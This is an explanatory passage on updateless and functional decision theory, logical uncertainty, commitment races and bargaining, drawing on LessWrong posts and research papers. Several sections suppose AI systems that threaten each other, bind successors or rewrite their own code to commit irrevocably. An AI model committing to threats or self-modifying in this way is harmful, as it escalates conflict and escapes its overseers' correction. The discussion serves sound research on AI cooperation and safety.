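The usual remedy is to make the agent explore by occasionally taking each action at random. It then tries the $10 and learns to take it nearly every time. But a random action can be disastrous, and it may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. Suppose a predictor that knows only what the agent knows estimates the probability that the agent will take the $5, and the agent receives $100 times that probability in addition to the bill it takes. The predictor can't tell which rounds will be random, so its estimate is the same whichever bill the agent explores. In the agent's experience, the $10 always pays $5 more, so it settles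 on the $10 and earns about $10 a round. An agent that reliably took the $5 would earn about $105. In the same way, the agent learns to defect against an opponent that is trying to imitate it, because the opponent doesn't foresee its random defections and so can't match them.

### An attempt to define the intervention

*Operationalizing FDT*, the 2026 post that raised the problem of double counting, tries to specify exactly what an FDT agent does when it sets the output of its own algorithm. Its test case is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which you are stranded in the desert and Omega will drive you to town only if it predicts that you will pay once you are there. Rescue is worth 1,000 to you and paying costs 1, so an agent that pays ends up with 999 and one that doesn't ends up with nothing. But when you have to pay, you can see that you are already in town.

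This complication can't arise with physical causes, because the effects of an act lie in the future and the agent has not yet observed them. In a logical graph, "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", and the agent may know it before it decides. Anyone defining the intervention has to settle whether the agent forgets such observations, and also whether it cuts the links between its output and the facts upstream. That gives four versions, with these results in the hitchhiker case:

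| | Agent keeps downstream observations | Agent forgets downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Cuts upstream links** | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| **Leaves upstream links** | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

The two versions that pay act differently in a logical variant of the termite letter problem. An agent has proved that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, and burning the money does nothing to keep it alive. The agent burns the money if it leaves the upstream links in place, but not if it cuts them. The writer is unsure which version is better, though the post's final recipe cuts the links. The writer also doubts that an agent that never updates on observations could end up with such a proof.

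All four versions presuppose a graph of which logical facts cause which. The post's starting point is that causal graphs encode patterns of conditional independence, meaning which facts stop being informative about each other once one knows a third. It makes three proposals for finding such patterns among logical facts:

- The agent could use its own probabilities for those facts. This works only while it is still uncertain about them, so it needs a way to forget a fact or return to an earlier state of mind.
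- If the agent uses a logical inductor, it could return to the inductor's probabilities at an earlier stage of computation.
- The agent could count two facts as dependent if the shortest arguments for them share structure, so that together they take less space to write than they would separately. This works even for facts that the agent already knows.

A commenter objected that the third proposal captures only positive dependence, since a proof of one claim can't make another harder to prove. The recipe also begins with the agent writing down "an intuitive guess" at the graph, which it then checks against the independence rules and revises. The writer says a proper formalization would eliminate this step. The post narrows Dai's question by explaining what to do with a logical graph, but it doesn't answer the question, because the agent still has to supply the first draft of the graph.

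### A digit of pi as the coin

Forgetting downstream facts isn't enough to make an agent pay in every case. Suppose Omega runs counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, having chosen the digit without knowing its value. Omega treats an even digit as heads and asks you for money, and treats an odd digit as tails. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying is worth as much as it was with the coin. If Omega then shows you that the digit is even, you refuse under the recipe in *Operationalizing FDT*, unless you separately adopt logical updatelessness and choose by the probabilities you had before learning the digit.

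*Two Major Obstacles* gives a more familiar reason to want this. If you don't know a secret, it may still be worth acting as you would if you did, even if it hurts you somewhat socially, because your silence then reveals nothing when you do have one. Poker players do this constantly. With ordinary evidence, a UDT agent does this by going back to its prior, but a logical inductor has no suitable prior, because its early probabilities come from a market that has barely begun trading and can be almost anything.

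Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argued that the difficulty isn't specific to any particular algorithm. Learning the digit might help the agent in many situations, including some it can't foresee. But if its choices depend on the digit, the version of it in the "even" case no longer acts for the benefit of the version in the "odd" case. The agent has to weigh these two advantages against each other for every fact it might learn. If it knew that the digit would matter only as a question on a television quiz, it could plan to use the digit there and ignore it everywhere else, but it usually doesn't know which situations it will face.

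Soto argued that learning everything and deciding afterward which facts to use only moves the problem to the choice of procedure for deciding. If that procedure depends on what the agent has learned, the agent has already lost the strategic benefit. Otherwise, the agent has settled the matter from its prior and is being updateless.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this picture of an agent that fears information didn't match updatelessness as he understood it. He argued that an updateless agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, and conceded that calling the agent scared was something of a caricature. He said the trade-off is about whether the agent lets its actions depend on a fact, which it has to decide from its prior. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and some will decide badly.

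The two agree about what an updateless agent does. Yudkowsky is right that information can't hurt such an agent by the standards of its own prior, but that guarantee means little if the agent fixed its prior after three seconds of thought. His defense works best in cases like the textbook puzzles, which come with a sensible prior.

Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent always has a reason to think clearly, and it still pays when Omega tosses an ordinary coin. It refuses when the coin is a digit of pi, but the commenter thought this loss acceptable because the case seemed rare. Soto, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, doubted that there is a sharp boundary between the two kinds of information. He was willing to set this aside, but he also saw no guarantee that other agents would respect the same boundary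 instead of exploiting those who did. The commenter was not persuaded and asked for a realistic case in which logical updatelessness is useful.

### UDT1.01

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) describes a possible case in which a powerful agent does better by relying on the simple beliefs it held earlier. The agent is dealing with a much simpler one, which will cooperate only if it can tell by quick reasoning that the powerful agent won't betray it. If the powerful agent simulates the simpler one in full and acts on the result, the simpler agent can no longer follow the powerful agent's reasoning and won't cooperate.

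In this series of posts, Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, tried to turn UDT into something that a computer with limited resources might run. UDT 1.1 requires far too much computation. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, an agent can face 1,023 situations, so it has to compare 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. Diffractor argued that this can't be improved much without assumptions about the environment, because an environment could reward one arbitrary policy and punish all the others. Diffractor's explanation for why work on UDT had stalled was that people wanted good behavior in every conceivable environment.

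Logical uncertainty makes choosing a policy even harder. An agent has to estimate what a policy will lead to, and Diffractor pointed out that the results of those calculations are observations too. If the agent also plans its response to every possible result, its policy has to cover far more cases, and working those out takes further calculations, whose results are also observations.

In UDT1.01, the agent therefore doesn't plan for everything. It uses its current beliefs to judge the ordinary effects of an act. For effects on branches that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its most recent earlier self that did not yet know which branch it would be in. The agent considers these earlier judgments but can override them, so it may break a promise worth one life when it discovers that the whole world is at stake.

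This requires an earlier self that can answer questions it never considered, and Diffractor suggests letting it think for a time proportional to the length of the question. For the trillionth digit of pi, that might be 12 seconds, which isn't enough to compute the digit, so the agent pays Omega. If Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent sees the answer at once and keeps its money. Oddly, if Omega spends months spelling out the position of a digit as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, the agent has time to calculate the digit and refuses to pay.

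One commenter thought that what matters is whether you trust Omega not to have done the calculation beforehand, not how difficult the calculation is. Diffractor built a modified logical inductor that can hold early beliefs about arbitrarily long statements, but got stuck on technical problems in making it work with the decision procedure. According to the first post, the project as a whole "didn't quite succeed". The project did give a concrete answer to how updateless to be, but only by ruling out most environments.

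### Open-minded updatelessness

A different line of work lets the prior change. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that have failed to think of some possibility. In its main example, Alice plays Chicken, a game where two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. Her opponent can predict her policy. If she will keep going whatever happens, a normal opponent foresees this and swerves. But this opponent keeps going, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some opponents might be crazy and never swerve. She loses 10 if they crash and 1 if she swerves.

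A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have assigned to crazy opponents at the outset and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If the probability is above one in ten, she swerves. A normal opponent who foresees this will keep going to make her think of crazy opponents. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer following the best policy, and they left logical uncertainty for later work.

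Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, went further and proposed that agents should eventually update on evidence as well. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given $10,000 each week to an agent that would have paid. The calculation never changes, so a UDT agent pays forever. Many people who would pay once would begin to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

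Demski sees this as a symptom of a general failure to learn. Suppose your prior gave you a 50% chance of being in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone with a policy of updating. If the rewards are large enough, a UDT agent with this prior will refuse to pay Omega even when it knows it is on Earth, because refusing is part of the policy the lizards reward. The claim that UDT agents pay in counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that the prior contains no such worlds, but a prior broad enough to learn from probably includes some.

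Under a condition he calls Eventual Learning, an agent behaves at any moment like a UDT agent whose prior includes everything it had observed up to some earlier time, which keeps moving forward. Such an agent pays Omega for a while and then stops. He doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy the condition. A commenter who had worked on the original proposal noted that, under that proposal, an agent revised its priors only when it thought of new possibilities or changed its principles for setting priors.

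The obvious objection is that an agent that expects to update has a reason to bind itself beforehand, and UDT was meant to remove this inconsistency. Demski answered that the objection assumes the prior is trustworthy. Suppose the designers of an AI have narrowed down the human prior to two candidates, and acting on a mixture of the two would be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. Even an admirer of UDT would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and update on the answer. Demski also knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would not modify themselves.

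Demski suggested treating the choice of policy as a bargain between possibilities. Suppose that you have $500, that Omega will ask you for $100 five times, and that you maximize the product of your final wealth in the two branches. Paying twice leaves $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times leaves $200 and $30,500, for a product of 6.1 million, so you pay only twice. Demski admitted that the analysis was rough, since in the branch where you pay, you get nothing from the deal and have no reason to bargain.

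In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turned the idea into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses, calculates how well each would do if the agent updated, and picks the policy that maximizes the product of the gains over that fallback. If the two results of Omega's toss count as separate hypotheses, the losing one still gains nothing from agreeing to a single mugging. If one hypothesis covers both results, it gains from paying. How updateless the agent is therefore depends on how the prior is divided. Demski says the proposal isn't perfect but addresses the problems he had raised.

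### When agents keep their decision procedure

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) supplied the missing theorem in a limited form in March 2025. It examines when an agent would have no wish to modify its later self. The proof for UDT 1.1 takes a few lines. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the behavior it produces, and not on whether the agent produces that behavior by rewriting itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behavior without it and is equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

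Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that fixes its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later self. Realistic agents make some decisions only when the time comes, and their earlier versions can't predict those decisions exactly. They therefore analyze UDT 1.0, in which the agent chooses each response separately. Their main theorem is that such an agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action, given several assumptions. Each modification may change only one response. The agent must know that it follows UDT 1.0, and must not expect the coordination failures that led Dai to replace that version. It must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

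These theorems cover uncertainty about the world but not about calculations. To show how they want an agent to handle uncertainty about calculations, Demski and colleagues describe a mugging with a biased coin, in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. You see some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should update on them and pay if your probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them. In both cases, a UDT agent with a good prior acts as though it had updated unless it sees an advantage in not doing so.

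They would like an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, so that it isn't stuck with the arbitrary beliefs it had before it started thinking. It isn't yet clear what should count as an observation when the agent has only been calculating. In a logical inductor, a full description of the agent's later beliefs is also far too long for its earlier beliefs to cover. The paper describes an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the second difficulty, and conjectures that a version of the theorem would hold for logical uncertainty too, given further conditions on the agent's beliefs.

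## Commitment races, bargaining and the lone defector, up to 2026

The theorems on self-modification in *Understanding Trust* are about one agent and its later selves. When other agents are around, a CDT agent can have a good reason not to modify itself. Dai calls his example 2TDT-1CDT, though it works the same with UDT. A pool contains two UDT agents and one CDT agent. An experimenter draws two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither player knows which kind of agent it is facing.

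Suppose the payoffs are the ones used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects). A UDT agent is equally likely to meet the other UDT agent, which will make the same move, or the CDT agent, which will defect. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, while defecting yields 1 because everyone then defects. The UDT agents therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 5 whenever it plays. If the CDT agent had turned itself into a UDT agent beforehand, all three would have cooperated and it would have gotten 3.

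Much of UDT's appeal came from cases in which a CDT agent would want to bind itself to act as a UDT agent does. The CDT agent doesn't want to do so here, so in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* Dai asked on what basis one could call UDT a clear advance. He considered the case natural, or at least less contrived than one where Omega punishes agents just for using UDT.

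CDT agents can outscore UDT agents without being rare. In a large population where a share p of the agents use UDT, cooperating UDT agents average 3p, while CDT agents average 5p + (1 − p). At p = 0.9, that is 2.7 against 4.6. UDT agents cooperate as long as p is above a third. Below that, they defect too and everyone gets 1. If payoffs determined which agents multiplied, CDT would spread. One commenter replied that UDT agents cooperate because they care about their own payoff, which is higher when they do, and that they could defect too if they cared about outcompeting others.

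### Replies to the lone defector

Another commenter saw only a familiar advantage, like being the only one who knows how to cheat. The commenter argued that you benefit when others think their choices are linked to yours and you know they aren't. But Dai pointed out that nobody in the example is being tricked. A UDT agent knows that it faces the CDT agent half the time, and cooperates because its expected payoff is 1.5, compared with 1 for defecting. The CDT agent does need anonymity, because UDT agents that recognized it would defect against it and leave it with 1.

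Another reply was that small groups always gain this way. If two groups enter a tournament and each picks the strategy that maximizes its own average score, the larger group cooperates because its members mostly meet each other, and the smaller one defects and scores higher. On this view, UDT agents are at a disadvantage because they act for a large group. Dai answered with the reverse case, in which a lone UDT agent among CDT agents meets only defectors, so it defects and gets 1 like everyone else. A minority gains only if the majority can cooperate, which CDT agents can't do. Dai also doubted that UDT agents care about their group at all, since they would exploit one another if they could do so without consequences.

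Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, considered a version with 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent. LDT, or logical decision theory, is his umbrella term for FDT, UDT and their relatives. He imagined adding an agent with a slightly different algorithm, LDT-Prime, that doesn't see its choice as correlated with the others'. It would defect and do as well as the CDT agent, but would still take one box in Newcomb's problem. So the advantage comes from being different from the other agents, which doesn't require CDT. But not everyone can gain this advantage, because, as Yudkowsky had noted in 2009, if all small groups reason their way to defection, they together form one large correlated group.

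Yudkowsky also argued that the tournament is unfair. Suppose Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up a certain $20 bill. An LDT agent leaves the bill alone. A CDT agent takes it and believes both agents had the same opportunity, because Omega has already left. Yudkowsky thought the LDT agent in the tournament likewise faces different consequences for the same act. But he conceded that such examples are fair by a CDT agent's standards, so they technically refute the claim that LDT does better on a strictly wider class of fair problems. He also granted that the tournament seems natural or realistic. The FDT paper's claim a year later that FDT appears superior in every fair problem therefore depends on whose idea of fairness one accepts.

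UDT agents could also defect whenever the pool contains a CDT agent, to discourage anyone from building one. They would each lose half a point on average, and the policy would only deter designers who respond to incentives, so it wouldn't prevent CDT agents from arising by evolution or accident.

All these replies assume that UDT agents cooperate with each other. Dai said people generally hoped this would hold even between agents with different source code, since otherwise the result would have little practical importance. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* disputes it even for near-identical agents. There is also a little evidence about the effect of training. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), the language model Kimi K2.6 favored CDT somewhat more after training on tasks resembling that dilemma, although Claude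 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory in all 100 trials.

The LessWrong post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* helps explain why UDT runs into trouble here. If all the players have the same utility function, each gets the highest possible expected utility when everyone uses UDT, so no player can gain by switching alone. This result covers the numbered copies that must give different answers, but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently. In 2026, a commenter returning to Dai's example after 17 years likewise said that the formal versions of UDT had been built for games of pure coordination. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* goes further, arguing that the concept itself breaks down when several agents have different aims.

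### The race to commit

Chicken again has losses of 1 for swerving and 10 for a crash, and a driver who keeps going while the other swerves now gains 1. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents who choose purely by expected consequences are prone to such races. They are bullies who will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards who give in to credible threats however those threats came about, so each wants to commit before the other does.

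"Before" refers here to an ordering that decision theorists call logical time, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and responds to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that makes up its mind without working out what the other will do has moved first. If one driver predicts the other by simulating her and finds that she will keep going, his best response is to swerve, even if neither has reached the road yet, so he would have done better not to simulate her. In 2009, Dai noticed that an agent with too little computing power to simulate its opponent can have the advantage, and he called such agents "stupid winners".

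Updatelessness was supposed to help because an updateless agent can learn what the other will do without changing its policy in response, but it still has to choose that policy from its early beliefs. Suppose each driver is 90% sure the other will look first and respond. Committing to keep going is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1 to her, and swerving is worth −1, so she commits. If both drivers reason this way, they crash and each loses 10. Neither will relent on discovering the other's commitment, because the other would have exploited a policy of relenting. The open-minded agents of Macé and colleagues can reconsider, but this leaves them open to manipulation.

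In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs only want to protect themselves. Each resolves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different textbook definitions of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose neither side can gain more than 12, and whenever A gains an amount u between 6 and 12, B can gain at most 24 − 2u. The Nash solution gives A 6 and B 12, for a product of 72. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 8. If B insists on 12 and A insists on 8, no agreement satisfies both, and they end up at war over which rule is fair.

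Kokotajlo responded to the objection that no intelligent agent would commit so foolishly. He argued that the agents would collectively benefit from thinking longer first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others, when it knows less. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but he expected that an AI could commit much more firmly than a person, simply by altering its code.

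### Bargaining before knowing a digit of pi

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) turns the question of how much an agent should know when it commits into a dispute between two parties. In its thought experiment, you are an agent that values only paperclips. Omega tells you it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found that it is odd. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put an agent that values only staples in charge. Because the digit is odd, Omega made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put you in charge. You check the calculation and confirm that it is correct.

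The staple maximizer now asks you to hand over control. It argues that before either of you knew the digit, you would have agreed that whoever got control would give it to the other. That deal would have been worth 0.5 × 10²⁰ paperclips to you, against 0.5 × 10¹⁰ without it. If you accept the argument, you make no paperclips. Dai asked how far the principle extends, and whether you should also honor the deal you would have made if you hadn't known the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

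One commenter at first thought you should keep control, because both parties can calculate the digit and, once they know it, the staple maximizer has nothing to offer. Dai asked what this commenter would do if Omega offered, before anyone had calculated the digit, to replace you with an agent that would hand over control. Accepting looks clearly right, so an agent whose decision theory leads it to keep control will want to replace that theory. After changing position several times, the commenter admitted being confused about the problem, and Dai said he was in a similar state.

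The puzzle is harder than counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, because the two parties disagree about which facts to set aside. You gain if both of you reason from the digit, while the staple maximizer gains if both of you reason as though you didn't know it. You would therefore have to bargain over what knowledge to start bargaining from. In Dai's practical example, two people building an AI together must decide how much weight it gives each person's goals. They can fix the weights now, while they know little about what the AI will be able to achieve, or have it calculate them later using a bargaining rule. Fixing the weights now may turn out badly for both, while calculating them later may favor one person over the other, depending on what the facts turn out to be.

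### Refusing unfair offers

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that sensible agents don't get into commitment races. Suppose you and another person are dividing $10. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6, and if you refuse, you both get nothing. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand gets the other person slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by making it or by committing to it early.

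This removes the incentive for anyone who knows your policy. It doesn't help against someone who committed while expecting you to give in, and honest disagreements about fairness still lose money. If the other person believes their fair share is $6 and you believe it is $4, you accept with a probability just under 2/3, and the whole $10 is lost more than a third of the time. Dai said he had been thinking about commitment races off and on since 2009, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

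*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) explains why solving the prisoner's dilemma doesn't settle bargaining problems. If both players in the dilemma want mutual cooperation, each can commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment. But bargaining has many efficient outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and the parties want different ones.

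### Kosoy's haggling agents

Kosoy proposed an answer in her exchange with Dai under the 2023 essay. Her framework, infra-Bayesianism, is a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can leave part of the environment's behavior open. The agent works out how much utility it could guarantee if the hypothesis were true. In "infra-Bayesian haggling", each agent starts by trying for the best outcome the game allows and gradually lowers its demands. Once a group of agents can jointly guarantee its members' demands, they lock in their strategies, and the other agents continue haggling.

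She first said that such agents converge to efficient outcomes, but then found that some of her claims were wrong. In her corrected account, every agent gets at least what it could have secured on its own. Two agents that lower their demands at about the same pace reach an efficient outcome. Very similar agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and they take turns in a version of Chicken where doing so is better than both swerving. But two very dissimilar agents can both end up defecting, and with three or more players the outcome can be inefficient even if the agents are identical.

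In Dai's three-player case, identical hagglers all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, those two may cooperate while it defects. If all three lower their demands at very different rates, everyone may defect. Kosoy answers Dai's puzzle by arguing that a CDT agent choosing a new way to learn would find at least one haggling method that does no worse than CDT, so it could adopt the better theory and remain a lone defector.

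But if everyone can choose how fast to concede, choosing to concede slowly is like refusing to swerve, and the commitment race recurs in the choice of pace. Kosoy argued that identical hagglers would both choose to concede quickly, but she thought no theory could get the best outcome in every game. Any sensible driver swerves against a rock with "straight" written on it, so the rock does better than an ideal theory does against itself. Dai objected that a rock isn't a decision theory, so nobody faces the question of whether to become one.

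He found her account of the three-player case plausible if the mathematics worked out, but he wanted to know how an agent should choose its prior, since the prior affects how fast the agent lowers its demands. He would find an arbitrary choice "pretty unsatisfying". Kosoy answered that priors are subjective, because each does best in the kinds of worlds to which it assigns high probability. That is reasonable for a single agent that is learning, but in bargaining the prior also helps determine who gets what, so two agents with different priors may each have a reason to prefer their own.

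### Making failed bargains less costly

Another approach leaves the demands alone and reduces the damage when they clash. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines safe Pareto improvements as changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.) Suppose two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each takes time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit before either learns that the other has. If they agreed in advance to replace an all-out fight with something less destructive, while still bargaining as if they would fight, both lose less and neither gives up any bargaining power.

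A surrogate goal works in a similar way. An agent comes to care about something unimportant, and gives in to threats against it as readily as it would to threats against what it really values. A blackmailer who finds the new threat easier to carry out will use it instead. If the agent refuses and the blackmailer follows through, the agent loses nothing important.

The difficulty is getting everyone to take part. An agent that expects clashes to do little damage may demand more, as people with insurance sometimes take more risks, and the other side will then refuse the arrangement. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied agents that act through programs that can respond to one another. They found conditions under which each agent wants to use the same improvement, and under which no agent does worse than if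 it had fully accepted the other's demand. If both agents demanded 60%, each would keep at least 40%. The result depends on assumptions about what the agents believe and what they can verify, and relaxing those assumptions is a goal of DiGiovanni's agenda.

It can also be hard to tell whether an improvement exists. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied this problem for commitments that others can verify only afterward. They found efficient methods for some settings but proved that other versions are NP-hard, which computer scientists generally take to mean that no efficient method works in every case.

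DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment, and that an AI or its developers could rule them out by mistake, for instance by strictly banning changes to the AI's values. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported a first round of tests for whether AI models make commitments that would unwisely exclude such agreements. It described its capacity for this work as very limited.

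### Would superintelligences coordinate?

A commenter on DiGiovanni's agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves. Yudkowsky has long expected that they would. He developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational superintelligences who knew all about each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommends the same suspicion toward commitment races.

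In 2024, Soto disagreed that such an outcome was very likely. In his view, superintelligences will coordinate if they start out confident enough that others will do their part, or if each thinks it safe to keep thinking about the others. An agent that fears losing bargaining power by thinking further may stop early and keep whatever policy it has. Whether superintelligences coordinate therefore depends on their priors, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good ones. Yudkowsky's expectation is most convincing for agents that already know each other's policies, but in a commitment race the damage happens before the agents have that knowledge.

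Kokotajlo's view is between the two. He thinks that people handle these situations fairly well and that agents worthy of being called rational will probably do better, but he still considers the problem one of his top priorities. Dai was less impressed by how people handle them, noting that they give in to empty threats and that governments negotiate with terrorists. He feared that an AI that learned bargaining from humans would be no better at it. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, raises a different worry about training. It argues that an AI developed by treating the world as a fixed source of feedback is unlikely to cooperate, because deploying it changes how the world behaves.

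Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could find a bargaining strategy with good properties before thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to, so that other agents' threats couldn't influence its choice. But two AIs that did this could still settle on different ideas of fairness, as in his original example.
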